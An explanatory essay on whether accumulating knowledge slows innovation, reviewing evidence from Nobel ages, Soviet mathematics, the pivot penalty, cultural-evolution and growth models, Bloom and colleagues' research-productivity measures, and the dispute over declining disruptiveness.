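Quantum mechanics is a rare case of new knowledge replacing the old. Physicists developed it between 1900 and the late 1920s to deal with puzzles that existing theory couldn't explain. Jones found that over this period, physics laureates earned their doctorates and made their great discoveries at younger ages. Both ages reached a low in the late 1920s and have risen since. Laureates in chemistry and medicine show no such dip. According to the Kellogg School of Management, physicists in the early 1900s mostly cited recent work, which suggests that older scientists gained little from knowing more about past research.

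A scientific revolution can therefore reduce the burden, as the objection says. But these data show only one clear case in a century, and its effect didn't last. Smaller simplifications happen all the time, such as better textbooks, or laptops that people can use without learning electronics. The age trends already include their effect, and training still became longer. In the patent records, age at first invention also rose in 29 of the 36 categories. The only statistically significant fall was in computer peripherals, where Jones had just 42 inventors.

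The dip in physics may also partly reflect the kind of work physicists were doing, since early quantum physics was unusually theoretical. Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age dynamics in scientific creativity*, found that the age at which laureates did their great work followed changes in both training and the share of theoretical work. According to Scientific American's account of the research, young scientists tend to do better at theory, which depends less on accumulated knowledge than experimental work does. Jones and Weinberg acknowledge that they haven't identified what causes what.

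### The release of Soviet mathematics

A better test of cause and effect would compare fields that suddenly gained knowledge with fields that did not. Something close to this happened in mathematics around 1990. Soviet mathematicians had led the world in several subfields, but their government restricted travel, foreign publication and contact with outsiders. Few Western mathematicians read Russian. When the Soviet Union opened up, foreign mathematicians in those subfields had far more to learn. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when a Soviet visitor told him that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

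*Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) compared the three subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strongest, such as partial differential equations, with the three where they had been weakest. It covered about 133,000 papers from 1970 to 2010 and left out any with a Soviet author, so that new partnerships with Soviet colleagues couldn't affect the result. The average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 before 1990 to 1.78 afterwards in the subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strongest, and from 1.26 to 1.55 in those where they had been weakest.

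Teams grew in both groups of subfields, so the test compares how much they grew. Teams in the Soviet-strong subfields were 6 percent larger than the others before 1990 and 15 percent larger afterwards, a relative increase of about 8 percent. The gap had been stable for two decades and began to widen only after 1990. Cheaper communication, costlier equipment and stricter degree requirements can't easily explain this, because they would have had to affect partial differential equations more than commutative algebra, starting just as the Soviet Union collapsed.

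Agrawal and colleagues also checked whether mathematicians were using the new knowledge. In a smaller set of papers from leading journals, citations to Soviet work rose more in the subfields where Soviet mathematics was strong. Mathematicians in those subfields also became more specialised. The number of narrow topics they had published on in the previous five years fell by about 7 percent relative to the comparison group, and by about 6 percent among mathematicians five years into their careers.

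Many Soviet mathematicians moved to the West, so they brought competition as well as knowledge. Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped with that of the newcomers published less, and that more of them moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. This competition might have led people to team up to spread their risks, and it might also explain part of the rise in specialisation. Agrawal and colleagues followed the same individuals over time and found that these people's range of topics narrowed by only about 1 percent, so much of the 7 percent may reflect a change in who was publishing.

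Japan offers a partial check on whether competition for jobs explains the larger teams, because there is no sign that Soviet mathematicians moved there in significant numbers. In Japanese journals, teams in the Soviet-strong subfields still grew by about 7 percent more than teams in other subfields, and by about 10 percent more in the less prominent journals, where foreign authors had less reason to publish. *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016) also reports the effect in other countries outside the United States. Competition for jobs therefore seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the market for mathematicians is partly global.

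The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Agrawal and colleagues compared the ten subfields of greatest Soviet strength with all the others, the extra growth shrank to about 4 percent. When they used the rank of every subfield, it was no longer statistically significant. By their rough calculation, new knowledge accounts for 24 percent of the growth of teams in the Soviet-strong subfields (8 percent out of 33). The rest came from other causes, or from knowledge that was accumulating in every subfield. Researchers may also find it easier to absorb knowledge that arrives gradually than decades of work all at once. And the study didn't measure how long mathematicians trained, so it supports the link between knowledge and teamwork but not the link between knowledge and starting a career later.

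### The cost of changing fields

If researchers have to learn more before they can contribute to a field, moving to a new one should become harder. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, described by Jones (2026) in *AI in Research & Development*, Hill and colleagues reported a "pivot penalty", a loss of impact when researchers move away from what they know. They scored each paper from zero, if it was very similar to its authors' earlier work, to one, if it was in a completely new area. The further researchers moved, the less likely their paper was to have a large impact, and patents showed the same pattern.

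The pivot penalty also grew between the 1970s and the 1990s, and had grown again by the 2010s. Jones takes this as evidence for the burden of knowledge, and quotes Einstein, who said in 1932 that researchers had to confine themselves to ever smaller areas because the amount a person can absorb is strictly limited. The data on the pivot penalty cover scientists as well as inventors and run almost to the present, while Jones's patent records stop in 1999.

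The penalty may have causes other than lack of knowledge. Researchers often measure impact by citations, and a newcomer unknown in the field may receive fewer for equally good work. Some people also change fields because their earlier research was going badly. If reputation and contacts have come to matter more, the penalty could have grown even if the fields became no harder to learn.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) studies applicants to doctoral programmes, who have little expertise or reputation to lose by switching disciplines. Those who tried to switch still faced a penalty in admissions, but it was about three-quarters smaller when one of their recommendation letters came from someone who published in the new discipline. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that connections account for much of the penalty at this stage. But the switchers who enrolled were less likely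 to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional research, so the admissions committees may have been right to worry about how much these applicants still had to learn.

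## Modelling whether accumulated knowledge slows innovation or stops it

Patents, prizes and mathematics papers suggest that innovators have more to learn than they used to, but they can't show whether innovation will eventually stop. It would stop if people needed their whole careers to catch up with what is known. But people might instead keep narrowing their fields and go on making discoveries, perhaps more slowly. Researchers have built models to see which assumptions lead to each outcome. Knowledge reaches a ceiling in some of these models and not in others, mainly because people can divide the learning among themselves only in some of them.

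### Copying the most skilled person

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, described a population of N people who practise a skill such as making fishing nets. Some are better at it than others, and everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best. The typical learner falls short of this expert by an amount α, the copying loss. Results also vary from learner to learner because of luck, mistakes and experiments, and β measures how widely they vary. A few learners end up better than the expert they copied, and the following generation copies the best of them. Average skill therefore changes by this amount in each generation:

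**change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)**

Here ln N is the natural logarithm of N, which rises by about 2.3 whenever N grows tenfold. The constant 0.577 comes from the curve Henrich chose to describe how learners' results vary. The whole second term is the average distance between the best of N learners and a typical one. Larger groups are more likely to include someone with an exceptional result, but the advantage grows slowly. Going from 1,000 people to 10,000 adds only as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

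If β is 1, a simple skill with an α of 5 improves by about 3.9 units a generation among 4,000 people and by 2.5 among 1,000. A harder skill with an α of 8 improves by 0.9 units among 4,000 people but declines by 0.5 among 1,000. The fall in population from 4,000 to 1,000 therefore slows progress in the simple skill but reverses it in the harder one. To avoid a decline, the harder skill needs about 1,700 learners and the simple one about 80.

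Many people learn crafts from their parents instead of seeking out the best expert. Henrich found that adding this to the model makes skills change more slowly in either direction, but leaves the number of learners needed unchanged.

### Mesoudi's ceiling

In Henrich's model, the copying loss differs between skills but stays the same as a skill improves, so a large enough population gets better at it forever. Mesoudi argued that the loss should grow with the amount there is to learn, because more complex knowledge takes longer to acquire and leaves more room for error. He therefore multiplied α by the average skill of the previous generation. Skill stops rising once this growing loss equals the gain from copying the best learner, which happens at:

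**maximum average skill = β(0.577 + ln N) ÷ α**

In this version, α is the fraction of the previous generation's average skill that learners typically lose. With α at 0.1 and β at 1, the maximum for 1,000 people is (0.577 + 6.908) ÷ 0.1, or about 75. The table gives the maximum for other population sizes and for an α of 0.05.

| Number of people | Maximum skill when α = 0.1 | Maximum skill when α = 0.05 |
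|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75 | 150 |
| 1 million | 144 | 288 |
| 8 billion | 234 | 468 |

Increasing the population from 1,000 to a million raises the ceiling from 75 to 144. Halving the copying loss while the population stays at 1,000 raises it to 150. In this model, better teaching raises the ceiling more than almost any realistic increase in population.

Progress also slows long before it stops. If α is 0.1, each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the ceiling. Starting from nothing, a population reaches half the ceiling in about seven generations and 90 percent of it in about 22.

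The ceiling is fixed only if the population stays the same size. If the population grows by 1 percent a year and a generation lasts 25 years, the ceiling rises by about 2.5 units per generation. Knowledge could then keep growing indefinitely, but by a constant amount each generation, so its percentage growth rate would keep falling.

The result also depends on Mesoudi's assumption that only the losses grow with knowledge. A larger stock of knowledge might also increase β by giving learners more to experiment with. If β grew in proportion to skill, the gains would grow as fast as the losses and the ceiling would disappear. We therefore can't use Mesoudi's equation to determine whether real knowledge has a ceiling without evidence on how both the gains and the losses change as knowledge grows.

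### A lifetime's budget of effort

A single number for skill leaves out that people have to learn some things before others, so Mesoudi also built a simulation in which knowledge is a chain of steps that people must learn in order. Each step has 100 possible versions, of which about half are useless and a few are very good. Everyone has a fixed amount of effort for their lifetime. They first copy what the previous generation knew, then use whatever effort remains to try to discover further steps. An attempt at discovery takes more effort than copying, whether or not it succeeds.

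In one set of simulations, each person had 1,000 units of effort. Copying a step took 5 units and each attempt at discovery took 10. If half the attempts fail, a person in the first generation discovers about 50 steps. A person in the second generation uses 250 units to copy these and has enough left to discover about 37 more. A person in the third uses 435 units for copying and discovers about 28. Each generation uses more effort for copying and discovers fewer new steps, until copying takes almost all 1,000 units at around 200 steps.

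Adding people to the simulation helped at first, because a larger population found better versions of each step. The benefit stopped at about 100 people when learners chose the best available version of every step, and at about 1,000 when they copied everything the most successful person did. Those numbers are so low partly because Mesoudi allowed only 100 versions of each step. But some limit would remain with more versions, since adding people doesn't increase the effort each person can make.

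Learners who copied everything from one successful person also reached a lower ceiling than those who chose step by step, because they copied that person's mistakes. Mesoudi suggests that Newton's alchemy and Darwin's mistaken theory of heredity could have misled later scientists in this way.

Some innovations make learning easier, as printing did, and some make discovery easier, as new instruments do. Mesoudi represented both by reducing the effort each required as knowledge grew. He started with 100 units of effort for copying and 200 for an attempt at discovery, so high that people could accumulate very little. Knowledge then grew slowly, accelerated, and levelled off at a much higher ceiling. Reducing the effort of discovery brought the acceleration forward more than an equal reduction in the effort of copying.

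Even then there was a ceiling, because Mesoudi made every step take at least one unit of effort to learn. A person with 1,000 units could never learn more than 1,000 steps. He added this minimum because learning would otherwise come to take no effort and knowledge would grow forever. The ceiling therefore depends on the assumption that learning always takes some effort, which is clearly true of people.

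The S-shaped curve from these simulations resembles one that Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, proposed in 1963. Price found that the number of papers in many fields doubled every 10 to 15 years, and argued that this growth must eventually level off. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like exponential growth, so the historical record fits the simulation but gives little support for its ceiling. The simulation also has only one chain of knowledge, which everyone has to learn in full. Mesoudi acknowledges that real knowledge has many branches, and that combining them is probably a major source of innovation.

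### The evidence from small populations

Henrich developed his model to explain what happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and about 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Henrich assumed that men and women learned different skills and excluded children and older adults, which left about 800 learners for each skill. The Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

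The archaeological record suggests that the Tasmanians lost some of their tools. At one site, Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago there was one for every 15, and about 3,500 years ago bone tools disappeared. Meanwhile, stone tools gradually improved. This is what Henrich's model would predict if isolation had reduced the number of learners enough to affect difficult skills but not simple ones.

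Other archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed. Vanderwal argued that grease and ochre on the skin may have protected people from the cold better than clothes did. Allen argued that giving up fish made sense where seals and seabirds were available. Bassett questions whether the Tasmanians ever fished, since the fish bones at Rocky Cape could have come from the stomachs of seals the Tasmanians butchered.

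Henrich replied by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. Tierra del Fuego is colder, and its people also lived on seals, birds and shellfish, but they had bows, nets, harpoons, sewn clothing and bark canoes. Their population was at least twice Tasmania's, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes it hard to attribute Tasmania's simpler tools to climate. It doesn't prove that population was the cause, because the two places differed in other ways and nobody had measured α or β for any of these tools.

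Comparisons among other societies give mixed results. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found that more populous islands in Oceania had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. Mark Collard and colleagues found that the risk of food shortages explained differences between hunter-gatherers' toolkits better than population did. Such tests are difficult because the model concerns how many people can learn from one another, which a headcount may not capture. A small group that trades widely could have more people to learn from than a large, isolated group.

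On balance, the evidence makes it plausible that isolation can make a small group lose its most difficult skills. It is too weak to show that population is the main reason some societies have more complex technology than others. We can also learn little from it about modern science, where millions of people can read the same paper.

### How specialists keep growth going

Everyone in Mesoudi's simulation has to learn the same chain of knowledge. In Benjamin Jones's growth model, which he published with his patent data, people instead choose how much of a field to learn and depend on colleagues for the rest. They first choose whether to become production workers or innovators, who earn royalties from ideas. People move towards whatever pays best, so every career ends up offering the same lifetime income. Innovators also avoid crowded specialities, where they would duplicate one another's work.

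An innovator then chooses how much to learn. Jones pictures the knowledge underlying a field as a circle, and each innovator learns one section of it. The section's share of the circle is the innovator's breadth of expertise. The circle's depth is the distance to the knowledge frontier, which grows as technology improves. The cost of an education depends on breadth multiplied by depth. Greater breadth brings more ideas but raises this cost, so innovators stop where learning a little more would cost as much as it earned them.

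Jones uses Greek letters for the quantities that govern these choices. They have the following meanings, with simpler letters for most of them.

| Letter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| χ | Opportunity: how existing technology affects the number of ideas each innovator has (negative if fishing out makes ideas scarcer) |
| c | Crowding: how much innovators duplicate one another's work |
| v | How much an innovator's breadth of expertise adds to their output of ideas |
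| d | How quickly the depth of knowledge grows as productivity grows |
| k | How steeply the cost of education rises with the amount learned |
| n | The growth rate of the population, and so of the number of innovators |
| g | The growth rate of productivity |

Jones proves that innovators always spend the same fraction of their lifetime income on education. Incomes and education spending therefore both grow at the same rate as the economy, g. But the amount each person learns grows at only g/k, because the cost depends on the amount learned raised to the power k. The depth of knowledge grows at d × g. If d is greater than 1/k, depth grows faster than learning, so each generation learns more than the last but covers a smaller share of its field.

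Putting an idea into practice requires knowledge of the whole circle, so innovators form teams whose members together have that knowledge. Jones assumes that forming a team costs nothing and that whoever had the idea keeps the proceeds.

Adding up the contributions of all innovators gives the steady rate of growth:

**g = (1 − c) × n ÷ [1 − χ + v(d − 1/k)]**

The last term, v(d − 1/k), represents the burden of knowledge by combining how quickly breadth shrinks with how much breadth matters. It appears in the same place as χ because narrower expertise, like fishing out, reduces each innovator's output. Both effects lower the knowledge feedback φ, which here equals χ − v(d − 1/k).

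Two examples give identical growth. The first has fishing out (χ = −0.5) but no burden. The second has no fishing out (χ = 0) but has a burden term of 0.5, because v is 0.5, d is 1.5 and k is 2. In both cases φ is −0.5, so if there is no crowding, 1 percent more innovators every year again gives growth of about 0.67 percent, and productivity doubles in about 104 years. The next table follows the second example over one doubling.

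| Quantity | Change while productivity doubles |
|---|---|
| Depth of knowledge | × 2.8 |
| Spending on each innovator's education | × 2 |
| Amount each innovator learns | × 1.4 |
| Breadth of expertise | × 0.5 |
| Ideas per innovator per year | × 0.7 |
| Number of innovators | × 2.8 |
| Total ideas per year | × 2 |

Each innovator has about 30 percent fewer ideas than before, but there are almost three times as many innovators, so together they produce twice as many ideas. Productivity has also doubled, so its percentage growth rate stays constant. Jones uses this to explain why research employment rose so much in the twentieth century without making productivity grow faster.

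If the number of innovators stopped growing, productivity would still increase, but by a smaller percentage each year. Jones describes two developments that could prevent this slowdown. Technology might start creating opportunities much faster, though χ would have to reach 1.5 in this example before a constant number of innovators could sustain constant growth. Or people might find quicker ways to learn, through better teaching or a scientific revolution that simplifies a field. Jones expects human physiology to limit how fast people can learn, however good the teaching.

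### Why only one of the models has a ceiling

In Mesoudi's simulation, nobody could reach the frontier of a field that took more time to learn than anyone had. A team in Jones's model could still reach it by dividing the field into narrower specialties, because a team can know more than one person can learn in a lifetime.

Jones's assumption is more realistic for modern research, where inventors have specialised and formed larger teams. Mesoudi's may be more realistic for small societies where everyone learns most of the same skills, and for problems that one person has to understand as a whole.

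But specialisation may have a limit. Team members spend time explaining things to one another, and someone has to work out which specialists to bring together. If this work grew quickly enough with team size, dividing a field further would eventually gain nothing, and a ceiling could return. Jones's model can't capture this because its teams need no time or effort to form and communicate.

Jones also measures the cost of education in money. Richer generations can spend more of it, but they can't buy more years of youth in which to train. He notes that longer training would slow growth further if the model also counted the time it takes. Jones therefore shows that a limit on individual learning doesn't have to stop innovation, but not whether real teams can go on dividing the work indefinitely.

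### More combinations than people can test

Both fishing out and the burden of knowledge could make research harder as knowledge grows. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *Recombinant Growth* (1998) that the supply of possible ideas also grows, because people make new ideas by combining old ones. A hundred ideas can form 4,950 pairs, and a thousand can form 499,500, about a hundred times as many.

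In Weitzman's model, people never run out of combinations to try, but testing them takes time and money, which limits growth. A hundred researchers who each tested ten pairs a year would get through the 4,950 pairs in five years, but would need 500 years for the 499,500. Growth never hits a ceiling, and its long-run rate depends on the share of income an economy spends on turning possible ideas into useful ones.

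Researchers could have far more combinations to test and still find good ideas harder to come by if almost all the new pairs are worthless. Knowing both parts of a pair helps people guess whether it is worth testing, so the burden of knowledge matters here too. Jones cites Weitzman's work as a reason broader expertise should make innovators more productive.

Specialisation greatly reduces the number of pairs of ideas that any one person can see. If two specialists each know a different half of a hundred ideas, each can see 1,225 pairs, but neither can see the 2,500 pairs that combine an idea from each half. With four specialists who each know a different quarter, about three-quarters of all pairs are split between two people. A team can find these combinations if its members talk to one another, but Jones's model doesn't include the time this takes.

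### Keeping up with colleagues

Researchers have to learn what their contemporaries discover as well as what earlier generations knew. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) models this as researchers climbing a ladder of knowledge. On average, each researcher acts once per unit of time. They can either innovate, which takes them up one rung, or assimilate, which takes them straight to the rung of a colleague further ahead.

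In the most favourable version, everyone knows who is in the lead, the leaders innovate, and everyone else copies them. Nunn and colleagues calculated that a community of N researchers then advances at about √(2N/π) rungs per unit of time. That comes to about 8 rungs for 100 researchers and 80 for 10,000, so a community with a hundred times as many people advances only ten times as fast.

This is because faster progress leaves people more to catch up on. Each innovation advances the frontier, and most researchers then have to copy it before they can add anything. Innovations make up about 8 percent of all actions in the community of 100, but only 0.8 percent in the community of 10,000.

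In the least favourable version, researchers don't know which rung anyone is on, including themselves, and they choose at random between innovating and copying a randomly chosen colleague. By the paper's formulas, even an enormous community can't advance faster than about 1.44 rungs per unit of time, while one person who worked alone and always innovated would advance 1. The best share of time to spend innovating falls from about 95 percent for two researchers to about 72 percent for a very large community.

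Nunn and colleagues suggest that this need to keep up could explain some of the fall in research productivity that others attribute to ideas getting harder to find. The chip industry can be used as a rough check, since its number of researchers rose 18-fold while its growth rate stayed the same. If each rung stands for a fixed percentage improvement, a well-informed community with 18 times the people should have advanced about four times as fast. Keeping up can therefore explain only part of the fall in the version of the model where researchers are well informed. It could explain nearly all of the fall in the version where nobody knows who is ahead, but chip engineers know much more than that about their competitors' progress.

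The model also leaves out the burden that Jones and Mesoudi describe. A researcher can jump any number of rungs in a single action, so a newcomer catches up as quickly at the thousandth rung as at the tenth. Progress in a community of constant size therefore never slows as knowledge accumulates. To represent a growing burden, the model would have to make longer jumps take more time.

### When AI condenses what people have to learn

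AI might reduce the burden by condensing existing knowledge into something people can absorb. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, built a growth model around this possibility. In the model, AI sifts and condenses the stock of knowledge, and researchers use the result to produce new ideas. The amount they have to deal with equals the stock of knowledge divided by the level of AI technology, so better AI condenses the same stock further.

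Researchers with too little of this condensed knowledge lack material to build on, and those with too much can't cope with it. Each researcher is therefore most productive at some amount in between. The effect of faster AI progress depends on how much condensed knowledge researchers have once the economy has settled into steady growth:

- If they have very little, faster AI progress leads to their having more, and each researcher becomes more productive.
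- If they have somewhat less than the ideal amount, faster progress reduces it further and makes them less productive. Mi and colleagues call this the "AI trap".
- If they have more than they can cope with, faster progress reduces the overload and makes them more productive.

The trap arises because AI discards information that would later have been useful. Mi and colleagues give the example of grooves cut into runways for the space shuttle, which engineers later used to stop cars skidding on wet roads. An AI tool that kept only what was relevant to spacecraft might have filtered out that idea before a road engineer saw it.

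Even in the trap, faster AI progress increases the economy's long-run growth. Steady growth requires the amount of condensed knowledge to stay constant, so the stock of knowledge has to grow at the same rate as AI improves. If AI stopped improving, knowledge would accumulate faster than people could use it, and growth would fade towards zero. When each researcher becomes less productive, the economy compensates by moving more people into research. A fall in output per researcher after the introduction of AI therefore wouldn't by itself show that AI was slowing growth.

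Mi and colleagues don't estimate any of this from data. They assume that productivity rises and then falls as condensed knowledge grows, so their model can't show whether any real field is in the trap. They also assume that only people can have new ideas. In Jones's later model of AI in research, machines take over research tasks, which is closer to what forecasts of self-improving machines describe.

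## Finding out why research yields less per researcher

In Jones's growth model, a growing burden of knowledge and fishing out can produce the same growth rate. To tell them apart, a forecaster needs to know how far research productivity has actually fallen and which effects would be unique to each possible cause. Bloom and colleagues made the best-known measurements of the fall.

### How Bloom and colleagues measured the decline

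Bloom and colleagues count researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker, because researchers differ in skill and a headcount would be misleading. A company that spends $10 million a year when that wage is $100,000 has 100 "effective researchers". If its product improves by 2 percent a year, each of them contributes 0.02 percentage points. If spending later rises to $60 million and the wage to $200,000, while the product still improves by 2 percent a year, the company has 300 effective researchers and its research productivity has fallen to a third of what it was.

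They made this calculation for computer chips, crops, diseases and the US economy as a whole.

| What they studied | Progress | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | Steady at about 35% a year | 18 times as large | Fell 18-fold |
| Yields of major US crops, 1969–2009 | Steady at about 1.5% a year | 6 to 24 times as large | Fell roughly 6- to 24-fold |
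| Heart disease and various cancers | Measured in years of life saved | Rose | Fell 1.2- to 25-fold |
| The US economy, 1930s–2000s | Growth slowed by about half | About 20 times as large | Fell 41-fold |

For the whole economy they used total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The 41-fold fall in research productivity works out at about 5 percent a year, so the United States would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

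### Disputes about the measure

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that Bloom and colleagues' result depends on what counts as one idea. If each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors on a chip, researchers became 18 times less productive. If each adds a fixed number of transistors, they became about 64,000 times more productive. Bloom and colleagues also use percentage gains for crop yields and absolute gains for life expectancy, although both rose roughly linearly.

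In a reply printed with the critique, Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit. They chose percentages because living standards have grown exponentially for more than a century, and they wanted to know what it takes to sustain that growth. If progress in some fields is only linear despite ever more researchers, they argue, exponential growth must be even harder to sustain. This is a good answer for anyone forecasting growth rates.

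The number of researchers is also uncertain. Bloom and colleagues' narrower count, which leaves out the chip companies' other research, reduces the rise from 18-fold to 8-fold. Guzey and colleagues then suppose that half of the remaining work had nothing to do with packing more transistors onto a chip, and that the average chip researcher had a quarter as many ideas because the best engineers had left for software. With those two guesses the rise disappears. But they call it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant, and Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone believes it did. The estimated decline in the chip industry's research productivity could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, but productivity does seem to have fallen.

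Total factor productivity is a poor guide to invention over short periods. In the United States it fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. In Italy it was lower in 2019 than in 1970. It also misses most of the value of free services such as Wikipedia. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) also doubt that such models and measures can answer the question in the title. But research effort rose about 20-fold, and even if true growth in the 2000s had been double the official figure, research productivity would still have fallen about 20-fold.

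Bloom and colleagues need the figure for the whole economy because the trend in one industry can differ from the overall trend. Chip research might get harder while new industries open up with plenty of easy discoveries left, as the chip industry once did.

A different objection is that growth depends on what happens to ideas after someone has them. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found no systematic fall in patenting for a given amount of research. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity also held fairly steady, but firms grew less than before once the analysis accounted for their patents. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by 50 percent since 1977, though it varies too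 much to be sure of a real increase. The number of patents per research dollar tripled among those whose wording differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on them.

A patent is a legal claim, and firms can learn to get more patents from the same invention. Fort and colleagues also found that the stock market now values the average patent less. Asterisk takes this as a sign that markets reward good inventions less than they used to. It could also mean that new inventions improve less on what already exists, which is close to what Bloom and colleagues mean by ideas getting harder to find.

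### What each cause would predict

Duplicated work is the easiest cause to check against these numbers, because it depends on how many people are searching at once. If it were the main cause, research productivity would recover when the number of researchers fell. Neither the burden of knowledge nor fishing out predicts that recovery, because having fewer researchers doesn't undo past discoveries.

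Duplication can't explain the whole decline. Chips improved at the same rate with 18 times as many researchers, so if duplication were the only cause, the extra researchers would have added nothing. Growth in the whole economy slowed, so there they would have had to do harm. Duplication could still explain part of the decline. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, found that companies were getting more out of each extra dollar of research. It also found that research was going out of date faster and that technological rivalry had risen sharply. If companies increasingly spend money making one another's products obsolete, each can earn a good return while the economy gains less. Science may have a similar problem. According to Physics World (2024), a study of 213 million papers found that knowledge has grown by roughly constant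 amounts while the number of publications has grown exponentially. One suggested reason is that the number of papers makes new discoveries harder to notice.

If the burden of knowledge is the cause, research productivity should depend on how long it takes to learn a field. Faster learning would then raise output per researcher even if it didn't increase the number of discoveries left to make. Researchers now start later, specialize more narrowly and work in larger teams. These trends all suggest that the burden has grown, but they don't show how much of the decline in productivity it explains.

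The patent records allow a rough guess. Teams grew by about 35 percent between 1975 and the end of the 1990s. If each invention had come to need that many more people, output per inventor would have fallen by a little over 1 percent a year, or about a quarter of the 5 percent annual decline in research productivity across the whole economy. The true share could be smaller, because teams also grew for other reasons, or larger, if narrow specialists have worse ideas. The measure used by Bloom and colleagues also mostly leaves out the extra years of training, because it counts people only after they start being paid to do research.

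Fishing out should affect even researchers who already know everything they need. It should also make a field's yield fall as people work through it, and yields should recover when they open a new field. Klüppel and Knott (2023), in *Are ideas being fished out?*, looked for it among US firms by estimating how the production of new knowledge changes with existing knowledge. They found that production rises as existing knowledge grows, so φ in the simple growth formula is above zero. But their estimate is a net effect, so the help from old discoveries could mask some fishing out. Even with φ above zero, research productivity still falls if φ is below 1.

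Klüppel and Knott found that research productivity fell from year to year even after accounting for knowledge and research labour. Yet the top firm each year was more productive than the top firms of earlier years. Fishing out and the burden of knowledge should hold back the best firms too, so this result fits better with a problem inside organisations.

Worse institutions would lower research productivity in some places and not in others, even among people working on the same science. Universities might reward safe projects, or large companies might take longer to approve anything new. The cause may also lie in markets. Asterisk cites work by Decker and colleagues, who found that the average US firm's productivity grew as fast as before, but less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones. Akcigit and Ates attribute most of the problem to lagging firms that no longer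 catch up with the leaders. These findings concern the use of inventions more than their discovery, so they could explain slow economic growth but not why improving a chip takes more engineers than it used to.

Each of the four causes has some evidence behind it, and none of these studies divides the decline among them.

### Whether papers and patents have become less disruptive

Some researchers avoid growth statistics and ask how often new work changes the direction of its field. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and found a steep decline since the middle of the twentieth century. Their score, the CD index, depends on what later authors cite in the five years after a paper comes out:

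**CD index = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)**

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only its references. The index is based on the assumption that a new paper has made older work irrelevant if later authors stop citing that work. The score runs from −1 to 1. A paper with an F of 6, a B of 2 and an R of 2 scores 0.4.

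Now suppose the database has lost this paper's reference list. No later paper can then be recorded as citing those references, so all eight papers that cite it count towards F, and its score jumps to 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that errors like this produced most of the trend. They found about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a perfect score. A software bug had left these out of Park and colleagues' charts, but the averages still included them. Most seemed to have no references, but when Holst and colleagues checked 100 of these papers and 100 of these patents by hand, they found references in the original documents for 93 papers and 98 patents. The errors were more common in older records, which made early work look more disruptive. Without these entries, the decline almost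 vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the decline remains when they leave out every paper without references. The average paper's disruptiveness ranking still fell by about 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. With Holst and colleagues' own statistical model, the average score fell by 0.082, nearly the difference between an ordinary paper and one that won a Nobel prize. They also blamed their critics' data. Of the 100 papers Holst and colleagues had checked, 48 were also in the Web of Science, the database used in the 2023 study, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there.

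Part of the disagreement comes from the scale. Most papers score close to zero, so a rise of 0.082 would lift a middling paper above 93 percent of the others. A change that looks tiny on a chart of averages can therefore move a paper a long way in a ranking.

*Nature* published the critique and a reply on August 12, 2026. The critique now had a more cautious title, "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption", but the two sides still disagree. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, maintains that almost all of the decline disappears once the errors are corrected, but adds that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, Park's business school, counters that a fifth of the works in the critics' sample are editorials, obituaries, book reviews and other non-research items. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after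 all* reviewed both cases and considered the question unresolved.

Other critics doubt the index even when the data are complete. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) point to citation inflation. As reference lists get longer, later papers become more likely to cite at least one of an earlier paper's references, which lowers the earlier paper's score even if science hasn't changed. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the index altogether.

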